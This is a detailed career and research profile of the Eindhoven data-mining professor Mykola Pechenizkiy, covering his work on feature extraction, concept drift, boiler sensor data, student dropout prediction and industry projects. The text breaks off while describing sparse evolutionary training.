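# Mykola Pechenizkiy: career and research from Jyväskylä to the Data Mining chair in Eindhoven

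## Studies in Kharkiv and doctoral research in Jyväskylä, 2000–2006

Mykola Pechenizkiy is a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands, where he holds the Data Mining chair and is founding director of the Center for Safe AI. Data mining is the search for previously unknown, useful patterns in large datasets. He trained in the field in Ukraine and Finland, and his doctoral research examined how to transform data before a learning algorithm runs on them.

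Pechenizkiy's *Curriculum Vitae* of 25 September 2010 lists a bachelor's degree (2000) and a master's degree (2001) in software engineering, both with distinction, from the National University of Radioelectronics in Kharkiv. He received a second master's degree, in mobile computing, from the University of Jyväskylä in 2001, followed by a licentiate (a Finnish degree between the master's and the doctorate) in 2004 and a doctorate in 2005. His Kharkiv master's thesis was on computerised adaptive testing, in which a program chooses each question based on earlier answers. His Jyväskylä master's thesis was on feature extraction, and his doctoral research grew out of it. According to his 2008 *Curriculum Vitae*, he had worked as an undergraduate on decision-making by software agents, with chess as the test domain.

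From January 2001 to February 2002 he was a software developer and system architect at the Niilo Mäki Institute, a centre for research on learning difficulties in Jyväskylä. On 1 March 2002 he became a researcher and doctoral student at the university's Department of Computer Science and Information Systems. He visited David Patterson's group at the University of Ulster from September to November 2002, and Pádraig Cunningham's machine learning group at Trinity College Dublin in April 2003 and for part of the summer of 2005.

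He defended his thesis, *Feature Extraction for Supervised Learning in Knowledge Discovery Systems*, on 20 December 2005. Seppo Puuronen was the chief supervisor. The second supervisor, Alexey Tsymbal, had defended his own thesis at Jyväskylä, *Dynamic Integration of Data Mining Methods in Knowledge Discovery Systems* (2002), and was by then in Dublin. The third, Tommi Kärkkäinen, had co-supervised Pechenizkiy's master's project. Ryszard Michalski of George Mason University and Peter Kokol of the University of Maribor reviewed the manuscript, and Kari Torkkola of Motorola Labs was the opponent, the examiner who questions the candidate in public. Michalski was a natural choice because Pechenizkiy had borrowed from him the idea of "constructive induction", which means searching for a better representation of a problem along with a rule that solves it.

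### Classifiers, features and principal components

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to classes. In a medical data set, each case might be a patient, the class a diagnosis, and the features recorded facts such as age or temperature. Accuracy is the share of unseen cases that the classifier gets right.

Pechenizkiy worked with three kinds of classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training cases and assigns a new case the most common class among the few stored cases closest to it. Naïve Bayes estimates how probable each feature value is within each class, multiplies those probabilities as if the features were independent, and picks the most probable class. C4.5 grows a decision tree by splitting the training cases on one feature after another until the groups are nearly pure, then prunes branches that seem to reflect chance patterns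 in the sample.

Extra features give a classifier more information up to a point, but they also increase the number of training cases it needs. That number grows linearly with the number of features for a linear classifier, quadratically for a quadratic one, and exponentially for methods that estimate the density of the data directly. With a fixed training set, accuracy tends to fall once the number of features passes a certain point, and more features also require more computation. Richard Bellman called this problem the curse of dimensionality in 1961. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are especially vulnerable to it because every irrelevant feature adds noise to the distances.

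One remedy is feature extraction, which computes a smaller or better set of input variables from the original ones before training. The linear methods that Pechenizkiy studied turn each case $x$, a column of $d$ numbers, into $y = w^T x$, a column of $k$ numbers, and the problem is to choose the matrix $w$. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this without using the class labels. It finds the eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix and sorts them by eigenvalue, which is the variance of the data along each eigenvector. The analyst keeps the top ones, usually enough to cover a set share of the total variance.

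Because of that omission, PCA can discard the feature that best separates the classes. For example, suppose two features, A and B, are uncorrelated. A has variance 100 and no relation to the class. B has mean 0 in one class and 2 in the other, the classes are equal in size, and the variance of B within each class is 0.25. Each class mean lies 1 from B's overall mean, which adds a between-class variance of 1, so B's total variance is 1.25. PCA ranks A first, with 100/101.25, or 98.8%, of the total variance. Keeping enough components to cover 95% of the variance therefore keeps only A, which predicts the class no better than chance. Yet if B is normally distributed within each class, a cut at B = 1, two standard deviations from each class mean, classifies about 98% of cases correctly. Rescaling both features to equal variance doesn't solve the problem, because the two directions then tie and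 nothing in the method favours B.

Class-conditional feature extraction brings the labels back in. It looks for directions that maximise R. A. Fisher's criterion of 1936,

$$J(w) = \frac{w^T S_B w}{w^T S_W w},$$

where $S_B$ measures the scatter of the class means around the overall mean and $S_W$ the scatter of the cases around their own class mean. For A the ratio is 0/100 = 0. For B it is 1/0.25 = 4, so the method keeps B.

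The parametric version of this method represents each class by a single mean, so with $c$ classes it can produce at most $c-1$ new features. For a two-class problem, that means at most one, however many features the original data had. The nonparametric version does not have this limit because it compares each case with the mean of its nearest neighbours in the other classes. It also weights the cases so that those near the border between classes influence the result most. With two classes, a case about equally far from both gets a weight near one half, and a case deep inside its own class gets a weight near zero.

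### What the experiments found

The thesis consists mainly of nine articles, two of which Pechenizkiy wrote alone. Most of their data came from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. The articles also used messier data from hospital records of acute abdominal pain and antibiotic resistance. For each data set, he and his co-authors typically made 30 or 70 random splits into training and test cases and averaged the accuracies.

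Tsymbal, Puuronen and colleagues, with Pechenizkiy as third author, ran the first comparison in *Eigenvector-based Feature Extraction for Classification* (2002). They measured the accuracy of a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier on 21 UCI data sets, using 70 splits of each. The middle column below gives their averages, and the right-hand column gives averages recalculated from their figures without the MONK-1 and MONK-2 data sets.

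| Feature extraction | Mean accuracy, 21 data sets | Mean accuracy without MONK-1 and MONK-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric class-conditional | 0.824 | 0.810 |
| Parametric class-conditional | 0.803 | 0.817 |
| PCA | 0.801 | 0.807 |
| None | 0.766 | 0.781 |

PCA was narrowly the worst of the extraction methods on average, and the nonparametric method was the best. Its lead came from two artificial data sets based on logic puzzles. In MONK-2, for example, a case belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes take their first value. On the other 19 data sets, the parametric method was slightly ahead. The more reliable finding is that using some form of extraction usually beat using none, even on data sets with few features. Tsymbal and colleagues also found PCA "surprisingly stable" because it came last on only three data sets.

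Tuning could greatly improve the nonparametric method's accuracy. The method has two settings, the number of neighbours and an exponent that controls how sharply the weights fall away from the border. On MONK-2, accuracy rose from 0.796 with the textbook values of 3 and 1 to 0.974 with 63 and 20. Tsymbal and colleagues tried 72 combinations per data set and chose by accuracy. They do not mention using separate data for this choice, so the tuned figures are probably somewhat too high. However, they report that tuning changed the ranking of the three extraction methods on only two data sets.

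In one of his solo articles, Pechenizkiy also varied the classifier, running all three kinds on 20 data sets, and added random projection, which picks the new directions at random. The nonparametric method was again often the best. The parametric method was very often the worst, and with nearest-neighbour and C4.5 classifiers it came last more often than random projection did. In a related article, a few principal components were added to the parametric method's features to make it more stable. This helped C4.5, which in effect selects features as it builds its tree, but Naïve Bayes gave erratic results on the combined set.

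It would be useful to know in advance whether extraction will help. Statisticians have a standard check for whether PCA suits a data set, the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin (KMO) criterion:

$$KMO = \frac{\sum\sum r_{ij}^2}{\sum\sum r_{ij}^2 + \sum\sum a_{ij}^2}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between two features and $a_{ij}$ is their partial correlation, with the other features held fixed. If the formula gives a value near 1, the features largely measure common factors, and the usual advice is to apply PCA only above 0.5. Pechenizkiy, Tsymbal and Puuronen tried the check on medical data with a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier. Every data set passed, but replacing the original features with principal components lowered accuracy, and adding the components to the originals never raised it. A likely reason is that the formula, like PCA itself, ignores the classes. The parametric method helped on some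 of the same data, when its extracted features replaced the originals for heart disease and breast cancer and when they were added to the originals for liver disorders. For diabetes and thyroid disease, no method improved on the plain classifier.

The three authors also tested the effect of sample size by training Naïve Bayes on shrinking fractions of the cases in ten data sets. With about 10% of the cases, the classifier was most accurate without feature extraction. From 20% upwards, the nonparametric method was the most accurate, and from 30% it beat the other methods even when they used all the data. The sampling method mattered only between 10% and 30%, where samples that preserved both the class proportions and the spread of the data gave better results.

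### Antibiotic resistance in a Moscow hospital

The most applied of the articles concerns bacteria that infect patients in hospital. Its data came from the Burdenko Institute of Neurosurgery in Moscow and consist of 4,430 laboratory tests from meningitis cases between January 2002 and August 2004. Each test measures one bacterium's response to one antibiotic, and the classifier predicts whether the bacterium is sensitive, intermediate or resistant. The 28 features describe the bacterium, the drug and the patient, including the patient's age, sex, department and days already spent in hospital.

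In such mixed data, a feature may be informative for one kind of bacterium and misleading for another. Pechenizkiy, Tsymbal and Puuronen therefore divided the cases before selecting or extracting features. They presented an early version of this work in Dublin in June 2005 as *Local dimensionality reduction within natural clusters for medical data analysis*. Using microbiologists' existing classification, they separated gram-positive from gram-negative bacteria, then divided the gram-positive ones into staphylococci and enterococci and the gram-negative ones into enterobacteria and non-fermenting bacteria. They called these groups "natural clusters" because they came from expert knowledge rather than a clustering algorithm. Within each cluster they applied three methods of feature selection, which keep a subset of the original features, and three of feature extraction, and compared the results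 with those of the same methods on the undivided data.

With a well-chosen extraction method, the local nearest-neighbour classifiers were significantly more accurate than the global one, and they always needed fewer features. However, someone has to find the right method for each cluster, and all the evidence comes from one hospital. The clusters themselves came from ordinary medical knowledge and required no computation.

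### Choosing among classifiers case by case

Dynamic integration, the subject of Tsymbal's doctorate, is based on a similar observation that each classifier makes its mistakes in particular regions of the data. Tsymbal, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2003) combined this method with feature extraction in an algorithm called FEDIC, which they presented in *Dynamic Integration of Classifiers in the Space of Principal Components*.

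The algorithm first trains an ensemble, in their experiments 25 Naïve Bayes classifiers built on different subsets of the features. It records which training cases each classifier gets wrong, using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set for testing. When a new case arrives, the algorithm finds its nearest neighbours among the training cases and looks up how each classifier did on them. Dynamic selection uses the classifier with the lowest error on these neighbours, while dynamic voting combines the votes of all the classifiers, with weights that depend on their local accuracy. If one classifier errs on 10% of all training cases but on three of the five nearest the new one, and another errs on 20% overall but on none of those five, dynamic selection uses the second. A fixed choice based on overall accuracy would use the first.

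This depends on finding the right neighbours, which is hard in many dimensions, so FEDIC searches for them in the space of extracted features. On 20 UCI data sets, the average gain was small. Accuracy averaged 0.822 with nonparametric extraction, 0.820 with PCA and 0.805 with the parametric method, compared with 0.815 for dynamic integration on the original features and 0.796 for ensembles combined in a fixed way. Results varied widely between data sets. On MONK-1, nonparametric extraction raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.942. On records of finished tic-tac-toe games, PCA raised it from 0.930 to 0.964, while the parametric method lowered it to 0.783.

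As Tsymbal and colleagues had predicted, feature extraction improved dynamic integration only on data sets where it also improved a single nearest-neighbour classifier. This is not very surprising, because both procedures run the same neighbour search in the same space. But it means extraction can be tested quickly on a single classifier before anyone builds an ensemble. The full account appeared in 2007 as *Feature extraction for dynamic integration of classifiers*, with Pechenizkiy as first author.

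### Interpretability and the limits of the thesis

No feature extraction method performed best on every data set, nor did any pairing of a method with a classifier. In *Feature Extraction for Classification in the Data Mining Process* (2003), Pechenizkiy, Puuronen and Tsymbal proposed a decision support system that would recommend a pairing based on measurable properties of the data, such as the number of classes or the noisiness of the features. Its rules would come from theory and from experiments on artificial data with known characteristics. The thesis develops the design further, but in 2005 Pechenizkiy still counted building such a system among the challenges ahead.

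He also considered how extraction affects people's understanding of a classifier. He distinguished interpretable models, where a person can read the trained classifier, from transparent methods, where a person can grasp the principle by which the method works. A decision tree is interpretable. A nearest-neighbour classifier is hardly interpretable, because it is a collection of stored cases, but its method is transparent, because people also reason from similar cases. Naïve Bayes is similar, and physicians like it because it adds up evidence for and against a disease much as they do. Extraction can make rules hard to read, since a rule about a weighted combination of age, temperature and blood pressure means little to a doctor, but it may make whole cases easier to compare by analogy. Pechenizkiy argued this conceptually, without an experiment, and left the study of how extraction affects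 interpretability and transparency to future work.

He acknowledged other limits. The extraction methods were all linear, and PCA uses only variances and covariances, so its components are uncorrelated but can still depend on each other in ways it cannot detect. The data sets were modest, and those in his 20-set comparison had at most 48 features, far fewer than the problems for which people normally use random projection. He wanted more experiments on synthetic data and stronger links to theory. He also noted that the t-test on repeated random splits, which is common in such comparisons, detects differences too readily because the training sets overlap, although Tsymbal had obtained the same results with other tests. In response to the objection that findings on much-used public benchmarks may be statistical accidents, he called for caution in drawing conclusions.

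After the defence he stayed in Jyväskylä as a postdoctoral researcher at the Faculty of Information Technology, from 1 January to 30 September 2006. He lists his subjects from those months as time-series data and concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and outcomes that makes a trained model less accurate. The time series were sensor readings from industrial boilers, a project he shared with Kärkkäinen. He also continued to work on feature extraction. In *Class Noise and Supervised Learning in Medical Domains*, Pechenizkiy, Tsymbal and colleagues (2006) examined its effect when some training labels are wrong. On 1 October 2006 he started as an assistant professor in Eindhoven.

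## First decade in Eindhoven, 2006–2015: changing data and student data

The new post was in TU/e's Information Systems group. Pechenizkiy's curriculum vitae of September 2010 lists him as an assistant professor and describes his research interest as the application side of data mining. He supervised master's projects of this kind, in which students sorted Dutch legal documents, worked on stock replenishment for the food wholesaler Sligro and modelled patients for Philips. TU/e's *Short Biography*, last updated in May 2015, lists him as associate professor in predictive analytics in the Web Engineering group, so he was promoted between those two dates.

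He went back to Jyväskylä for two to four weeks every year from 2006 to 2010. Since June 2013 he has also been an adjunct professor (*dosentti* in Finnish) of data mining for industrial applications there. The post is at the Department of Mathematical Information Technology, which he sometimes shortens to "MIT".

### When the data change

Pechenizkiy had already encountered concept drift in his work on antibiotics. Bacteria become resistant to drugs that used to kill them, so a classifier trained on old laboratory tests gradually becomes less accurate. In 2008 Puuronen, Pechenizkiy and Tsymbal returned to antibiotic resistance and tested ensembles of classifiers on drifting data. According to the abstract in Pechenizkiy's *Preprints of Publications and Submissions*, choosing features locally could make the ensembles more accurate. This mattered more for ensembles with fixed voting rules than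 for dynamic integration, which already picks classifiers case by case.

The main reference on the subject, *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2014), came six years later. Pechenizkiy was the fourth of its five authors, alongside João Gama, Indrė Žliobaitė, Albert Bifet and Abdelhamid Bouchachia. With 3,076 citations in Scopus, it is by far the most cited of the works featured on his profile in the Eindhoven University of Technology research portal.

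Gama and colleagues define drift between two times $t_0$ and $t_1$ as

$$\exists X : p_{t_0}(X,y) \neq p_{t_1}(X,y).$$

This means that for at least one input $X$, the joint probability of that input and the outcome $y$ differs between the two times. The joint probability is the product of $p(X)$, how often the input occurs, and $p(y|X)$, how likely each outcome is given the input. Real drift is a change in $p(y|X)$, with or without a change in $p(X)$. Virtual drift is a change in $p(X)$ only, although researchers have used the term in several conflicting ways.

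Their example is a filter that picks out property news for someone looking for a flat. Suppose 70 of every 100 articles are about ordinary homes and 30 about holiday homes, and the filter passes only the first kind. If a housing crisis shifts the mix to 90 and 10, the filter still classifies every article correctly. If the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, the filter misclassifies every article, even though the mix can stay at 70 and 30. Only the reader's reactions, not the incoming articles, reveal this second change, so methods for real drift usually depend on feedback about past predictions.

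Drift also varies in speed. It is sudden when an engineer replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and incremental when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift the old and new situations alternate for a while, as when a reader keeps going back to an earlier interest before dropping it. In recurring drift an old situation returns, as in fashion. A single odd measurement is not drift, and a good system ignores it. But the first few cases after a sudden change look much like a run of odd measurements, so a system that reacts faster will also raise more false alarms.

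### The parts of an adaptive learner

For each new case, an adaptive learner predicts the outcome, compares the prediction with the true outcome once that is known, and updates its model. Gama and colleagues divide such a system into four modules: memory, learning, loss estimation and change detection.

Memory determines which past cases the model trains on. The simplest form is a sliding window of a fixed number of recent cases. A short window lets the model adapt quickly but leaves it with little data in quiet periods, while a long one provides more data but slows adaptation. Some systems therefore shrink the window after signs of change and let it grow otherwise. Others keep every case and give it a weight of $e^{-\lambda j}$, where $j$ is its age in steps. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a case 100 steps old has 0.37 times the weight of a new one, and a case 500 steps old has less than 0.01 times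 the weight. All these schemes are based on the assumption that recent data are the most relevant, which fails when the data are noisy or an old situation returns.

The learning module can rebuild the model from stored cases or adjust the existing one. Some systems do this continuously, whether or not anything has changed, and others do it only after an alarm. A system may also run several models side by side, or keep retired ones in case the conditions they suited return.

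Loss estimation tracks how often the model is wrong. This is straightforward when true outcomes arrive promptly, but they often arrive late or never. Gama and colleagues point out that this is a dilemma, because nobody would need the predictions if true answers were easy to obtain.

Change detection is the only optional module in the system. Many online learners adapt without it because new cases reduce the influence of old ones, but they respond slowly to abrupt changes. An explicit detector also gives users information about when and how fast the process changed.

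One family of detectors comes from factory quality control. After $i$ cases with a running error rate of $p_i$, the standard error is

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

The detector stores $p_{min}$ and $\sigma_{min}$, the values of $p_i$ and $\sigma_i$ when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when the current sum reaches $p_{min} + 2\sigma_{min}$ and an alarm at $p_{min} + 3\sigma_{min}$.

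Suppose the lowest point came after 400 cases, with an error rate of 0.10. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90/400} = 0.015$, the warning level 0.13 and the alarm level 0.145. If a sudden change then raises the model's true error rate to 0.30, the running rate will be about 0.115 after 32 more cases, and adding the standard error of 0.015 brings it to the warning level. By 70 cases after the change, the rate is about 0.130 and the sum passes the alarm level. The 38 cases between warning and alarm give a rough measure of the speed of the change, since a slower drift would take longer to get from one level to the other.

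This detector reacts more slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate had stayed at 0.10 for 4,000 cases, the alarm level would be lower, at about 0.114, but each new case would also change the running average much less. The same jump to 0.30 would then take about 200 cases to detect. ADWIN, which Bifet had developed with Ricard Gavaldà, avoids this by comparing the older and newer parts of a window of recent values. When their averages differ by more than chance would plausibly allow, it discards the older part. Comparing windows takes more memory and computation than storing two numbers, but it may locate the change more precisely.

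### Weighing fuel in a boiler

The quality-control detector works only if wrong predictions can be identified. Nobody could identify them at the time in Pechenizkiy's best-known application of drift detection, which involved circulating fluidised bed boilers. These boilers burn solid fuel among hot particles kept moving by a stream of air. He had worked on them in Jyväskylä in 2006 and continued in Eindhoven with Kärkkäinen's group and VTT, the Finnish technical research centre.

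To control such a boiler, operators need to know how much fuel is entering it at each moment. Eindhoven University of Technology's *About the project* explains that an uneven fuel feed disturbs the burning rate and oxygen level and may raise carbon dioxide emissions. Biofuels make the problem worse because they are less uniform than coal and react very readily.

Scales under the fuel container weigh the remaining fuel, and the flow is the rate at which that weight falls. But the scales pick up interference from the machine's moving parts. Workers refill the container by hand, at irregular times and each in their own way. The signal also contains outliers, all in one direction, that are easy to mistake for real changes.

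Refilling can hide the rate at which a boiler burns fuel. Suppose a container starts with 500 kg and loses 1 kg a minute, and after half an hour someone adds 200 kg. A straight line fitted to the whole hour rises by about 4 kg a minute, even though the boiler burns fuel throughout. Separate lines fitted before and after the refill both give the correct loss of 1 kg a minute. So the system has to detect the refill quickly and start again, without doing so every time the scales jump.

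Jorn Bakker, Pechenizkiy, Žliobaitė, Andriy Ivannikov and Kärkkäinen (2009) built a system of this kind in *Handling Outliers and Concept Drift in Online Mass Flow Prediction in CFB Boilers*. It switched between regression models whenever it detected a change. They compared three ways of detecting the change, and added noise filtering, a window of recent readings and a step that identified the current state of the process. They tested the system on data from a pilot boiler. The paper won the best paper award at SensorKDD 2009, a workshop on sensor data.

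In their later survey, Gama and colleagues judged that general-purpose detectors such as ADWIN gave reasonable results on this problem, whether they monitored the raw signal or the prediction error. Accounting for the boiler's peculiarities could improve the results further. This modest finding is believable because the worst errors came from quirks that general methods are not designed to handle.

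The true fuel flow was not available even afterwards, so the researchers had to reconstruct it from the historical signal and measure accuracy against the reconstruction. The same five authors made this kind of evaluation a main theme of their follow-up, *Online mass flow prediction in CFB boilers with explicit detection* (2010), and stressed how much it depends on knowledge of the process. Their data came from a laboratory-scale experimental boiler, so the results are limited evidence of how well the method would perform in a working power plant.

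The 2009 system dealt with abrupt changes. Three years later, *Quantile index for gradual and abrupt change detection*, by Alexandr Maslov, Pechenizkiy and colleagues, proposed a simple heuristic that covered gradual changes as well, again for sensor data full of noise and outliers. Maslov was a doctoral student at both Eindhoven and Jyväskylä.

### From drift to context

Much of this research belonged to the project Handling Concept Drift in Adaptive Information Systems (HaCDAIS). NWO, the Dutch research council, funded it from September 2008 to August 2012, with Pechenizkiy as principal investigator and Bakker as the doctoral student. Several of Pechenizkiy's co-authors visited Eindhoven in those years. Ivannikov worked there on the boiler problem from February to April 2009, Žliobaitė came from Vilnius twice in 2009, and Bifet visited in August 2010. Pechenizkiy and Žliobaitė ran a workshop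 under the project's name at a European machine learning conference in 2010.

By then they were also working on the related question of whether a system could recognise its circumstances and choose a model to suit them. Žliobaitė, Bakker and Pechenizkiy (2009) tried this on a food wholesaler's sales in *Towards Context Aware Food Sales Prediction*. Demand for some products follows a clear pattern, while for others a moving average of recent sales is hard to beat. Their system first sorted products by the structure of their past sales, then picked a forecasting method for each type. It could outperform simple forecasts on some groups of products, provided the sorting was right. According to the abstract in Pechenizkiy's publication list, the sorting proved difficult.

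Context-Aware Predictive Analytics (CAPA) was a project on this idea. Pechenizkiy's homepage at Eindhoven University of Technology lists him as the project's principal investigator from 2011 to 2016. STW, a Dutch foundation for applied research, funded it, and the postdoctoral researchers Jeroen De Knijf and Anne Driemel worked on analyzing web data.

In 2021 Pechenizkiy, Ben Halstead, Yun Sing Koh, Bifet and others studied recurring drift. They looked at how a system should manage its memory of past concepts and how it could tell them apart using "fingerprints" that combine supervised and unsupervised information. Their 2022 article added a way to analyse and repair the adaptation process.

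### Student data

Educational data mining applies data mining to records of students and their learning. Pechenizkiy had worked on a related topic, adaptive testing, in his Kharkiv thesis, and in Eindhoven educational data mining became his second main subject. Universities already held records of enrolments and grades, and online teaching added much more detailed data. Eindhoven University of Technology's page on his work mentions students' use of video lectures and quizzes, and the successive versions of code they submit for software projects.

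The best-documented example is *Predicting Students Drop Out* (Dekker, Pechenizkiy and Vleeshouwers, 2009), a study of first-year electrical engineering students. Gerben Dekker carried it out during an internship at TU/e from October 2008 to March 2009. The aim was to predict, either before students started or after their first semester, which of them would drop out, and to find out what distinguished the successful ones.

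Dekker and colleagues found that decision trees, which staff can read and check, made correct predictions for 75 to 80% of students. How good that is depends on how many students leave. If 40% left, predicting success for everyone would be right 60% of the time, and the trees would be a clear improvement. If only 20% left, predicting success for everyone would be right 80% of the time, the same as the trees' best result.

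Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, but a university may consider some mistakes worse than others. Dekker and colleagues therefore used cost-sensitive learning, which weights errors differently. Suppose that missing a student who will leave is three times as bad as worrying one who would have stayed. For a student with probability $p$ of leaving, saying nothing has an expected penalty of $3p$ and a warning has an expected penalty of $1-p$. The warning is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 0.25, whereas a classifier that maximises accuracy would warn only above 0.5. They also examined the misclassified students and identified ways to improve the predictions without collecting more data.

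A university that can predict which students will leave still has to work out what to do about it. Pechenizkiy addressed this problem in a December 2010 talk in Sydney, subtitled "Learning to Effectively Help Those Who Need Help". That year he also co-wrote a paper on decision trees that avoid discrimination.

Pechenizkiy also studied the routes students take through a degree. Process mining reconstructs a procedure from a log of events, and Nikola Trčka and Pechenizkiy (2009) adapted it to education in *From Local Patterns to Global Models*. Students repeat courses, postpone them or take them in an unexpected order, so a model that reproduces every route soon becomes unreadable. Trčka and Pechenizkiy proposed starting from templates for the patterns that matter in a curriculum, such as a requirement that students pass one course before taking another. The software can then check real records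 against the official rules as well as discover what students actually do. The two researchers illustrated the approach with their own department's student database.

From March to October 2012, Pechenizkiy led a pilot based on similar ideas. SURF, the Dutch organisation for computing in education and research, funded it under the name CurriM, short for "curriculum mining". The intended users included students, who might want to know whether their study plan met the rules, which courses to take next or whether they were likely to graduate on time. He and his colleagues also explored measuring students' stress during exam periods and project deadlines, so that students could see how it related to their results and learn to manage it.

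### Building the field

Educational data mining was still a small field when Pechenizkiy entered it, and he did a good deal of its organising. He co-chaired two workshops in 2007, a year before the first international conference on the subject, and another in 2009. He visited Sebastián Ventura in Córdoba in July 2009, and Ventura came to Eindhoven that November. Pechenizkiy and Ventura edited the *Handbook of Educational Data Mining* (2010) with Cristóbal Romero and Ryan Baker. Pechenizkiy also co-wrote its introduction and, with Trčka and the process-mining researcher Wil van der Aalst, a chapter on process mining.

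He co-chaired the fourth International Conference on Educational Data Mining, held in Eindhoven on 6–8 July 2011, and helped organise the 2015 conference. He joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Educational Data Mining* in 2008, and his homepage lists him as an associate editor from 2014 to 2016. From 2016 to 2018 he was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Learning Technologies*.

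In 2015 he became president of the International Educational Data Mining Society. The biography of May 2015 gives his term as 2015–2017, but the more recent Eindhoven University of Technology homepage gives 2015–2019, so he probably served a second term. The university's research portal, which lists projects that began in 2025, still describes him as president, but this is almost certainly out of date.

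## The Data Mining chair: appointment, group, collaborators and offices held

Wil van der Aalst advertised on 25 February 2015 for a full professor to found a data mining research group at TU/e (*Vacancy*, 2015). The post was part of the Data Science Center Eindhoven, an initiative of more than 25 research groups. In the university's Information Systems section, Van der Aalst already led process mining and business process management, and Paul De Bra led web engineering, data mining and databases. The new group was to complement these areas, and its professor would choose its research focus, develop courses and work with companies in the region. Applications closed on 30 April 2015.

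Pechenizkiy worked in the same section, and his biography of May 2015 still lists him as an associate professor. He gave his inaugural lecture, "Responsible Predictive Analytics", in September 2017, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Invited Talks, Tutorials, Panels, Paper and Poster Presentations*. He therefore became a full professor between those dates, possibly well before the lecture, since Dutch professors often give it a year or more after taking up a chair. It is unclear whether he answered Van der Aalst's advertisement.

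The Data Mining group belongs to TU/e's Data and AI cluster, which Pechenizkiy also chaired in 2024. In January of that year the cluster had 18 professors, 41 doctoral students and 11 other staff, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *PhD-TA Exceptional Model Mining on time-varying data* (2024). By August 2026 the cluster had six groups.

### Colleagues and doctoral students

Wouter Duivesteijn held a post in Ghent until 31 August 2016, according to researchportal.be's *Wouter Duivesteijn*. In January 2017 he and Pechenizkiy began jointly supervising three new doctoral students in Eindhoven. Duivesteijn specialises in exceptional model mining, the search for subgroups of a dataset that behave unusually and have a short, readable description. In a set of house sales, for example, price may rise steeply with floor area overall but hardly at all among houses built before 1930 and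 near the station.

The search is difficult because there are so many possible descriptions. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 9,920 descriptions of up to three conditions, and with 100 features about 1.3 million. Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy have worked on such searches in data about people's movements and, in 2024, in data on the mathematical abilities of Finnish primary school children.

Two other collaborators, Vlado Menkovski and Joaquin Vanschoren, now lead their own groups in the cluster. Menkovski applies machine learning to the physical sciences. Around 2017, he and Pechenizkiy were supervising a doctoral project on text mining. Vanschoren founded OpenML, an open science platform for machine learning. Decebal Mocanu, who brought sparse training to the collaboration, held posts at both TU/e and the University of Twente in 2021. By June 2026, TU/e's *Members of groups* listed him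 among the cluster's former assistant professors. Elahe Arani was an assistant professor in the Data Mining group by March 2026.

Pechenizkiy's older homepage at Eindhoven University of Technology, from about 2017, lists twelve then-current doctoral candidates, with subjects ranging from brain networks to sensor data. His Mathematics Genealogy Project entry lists seven students who completed doctorates under him between 2012 and 2022, but the list is incomplete. It omits, for example, Yulong Pei, who began a doctorate with him and George Fletcher in September 2015 and is now an assistant professor in the cluster.

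### Work with banks, insurers and manufacturers

Many of the group's projects start with a company's problem. In 2016 Pechenizkiy's master's students predicted how long aircraft take on their final approach, analysed data from Philips lamps and worked with the football club PSV to explain match results by the quality of scoring chances.

The best-documented collaboration is RATE-Analytics, which he led from 2016 to 2020 with the bank Rabobank, the insurer Achmea and Tilburg University. The two companies and NWO funded it. Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk explain in *RATE-Analytics* (2024) that experts are unlikely to rely on a model they don't trust, and that a good test score may not be reason enough to trust it. In insurance fraud, nobody knows for certain which past cases were fraudulent, so developers train the model on the judgements of human investigators. The model can learn the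 investigators' biases, and it will score well for reproducing them if the test labels come from the same people.

Dennis Collaris, who completed his doctorate in 2022, built visual tools for inspecting such models. For a single prediction, ExplainExplore shows how much each feature contributed, what similar cases look like and how small changes to the input affect the result. StrategyAtlas covers a whole model by grouping the cases in which the model uses the features in similar ways. Data scientists at Achmea used ExplainExplore in debtor management and StrategyAtlas to improve a model that automatically accepts insurance applications.

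These accounts come from the tools' own developers, and each covers a single project. The only quantitative user test Collaris and colleagues describe is an online survey of 22 machine learning and visualisation professionals. It tested a separate type of chart, which plots a feature's contribution against its value. Participants interpreted this chart faster and more accurately than earlier ones. The researchers also found that small differences between explanation techniques could lead people to very different interpretations.

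Rabobank was mainly interested in fraud and in "know your customer" checks, in which banks verify customers' identities and assess the risks they pose. The researchers developed methods to find suspicious groups of accounts as well as single ones, because transfers may form a ring in money laundering and a tree in a pyramid scheme.

They also returned to concept drift. A bank may find out only much later which customers default, so the researchers looked for drift without using outcomes, by checking for changes in which features influenced the predictions. This method misses real drift when the mix of customers stays the same.

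In July 2026 the research portal of Eindhoven University of Technology listed Pechenizkiy as project manager of four projects that were still running:

- Knowledge & Physics Informed AI, from 2022 to 2028.
- Synergies, an EU-funded project that includes Vanschoren, from June 2024 to May 2027.
- Holistic Design Automation for Semiconductor Manufacturing, from 2025 to 2030.
- Foundation for Industry (FIND), on large AI models for the high-tech industry, from 15 September 2025 to 14 September 2031.

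A project on automated driving with several vehicles, AMADeuS, had ended in April 2026.

### Sparse training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that training adjusts. In a dense network, every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. Dense networks usually have more weights than they need to fit their training data, which researchers call over-parameterization. The extra weights help training but make it use more computing resources. Pruning removes the least useful connections from a trained network, which reduces the resources needed to run it but not those needed to train it. Sparse training leaves out most possible connections from the start.

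Mocanu and colleagues had established a method of this kind in 2018 under the name Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET). It works as follows:

1. Choose a small share of the possible connections at random and give them starting weights.
2. Train these weights for a fixed number of steps.
3. Remove a set share of the connections, starting with those whose weights are closest to zero.
4. Add the same number of new connections at random, then return to step 2.

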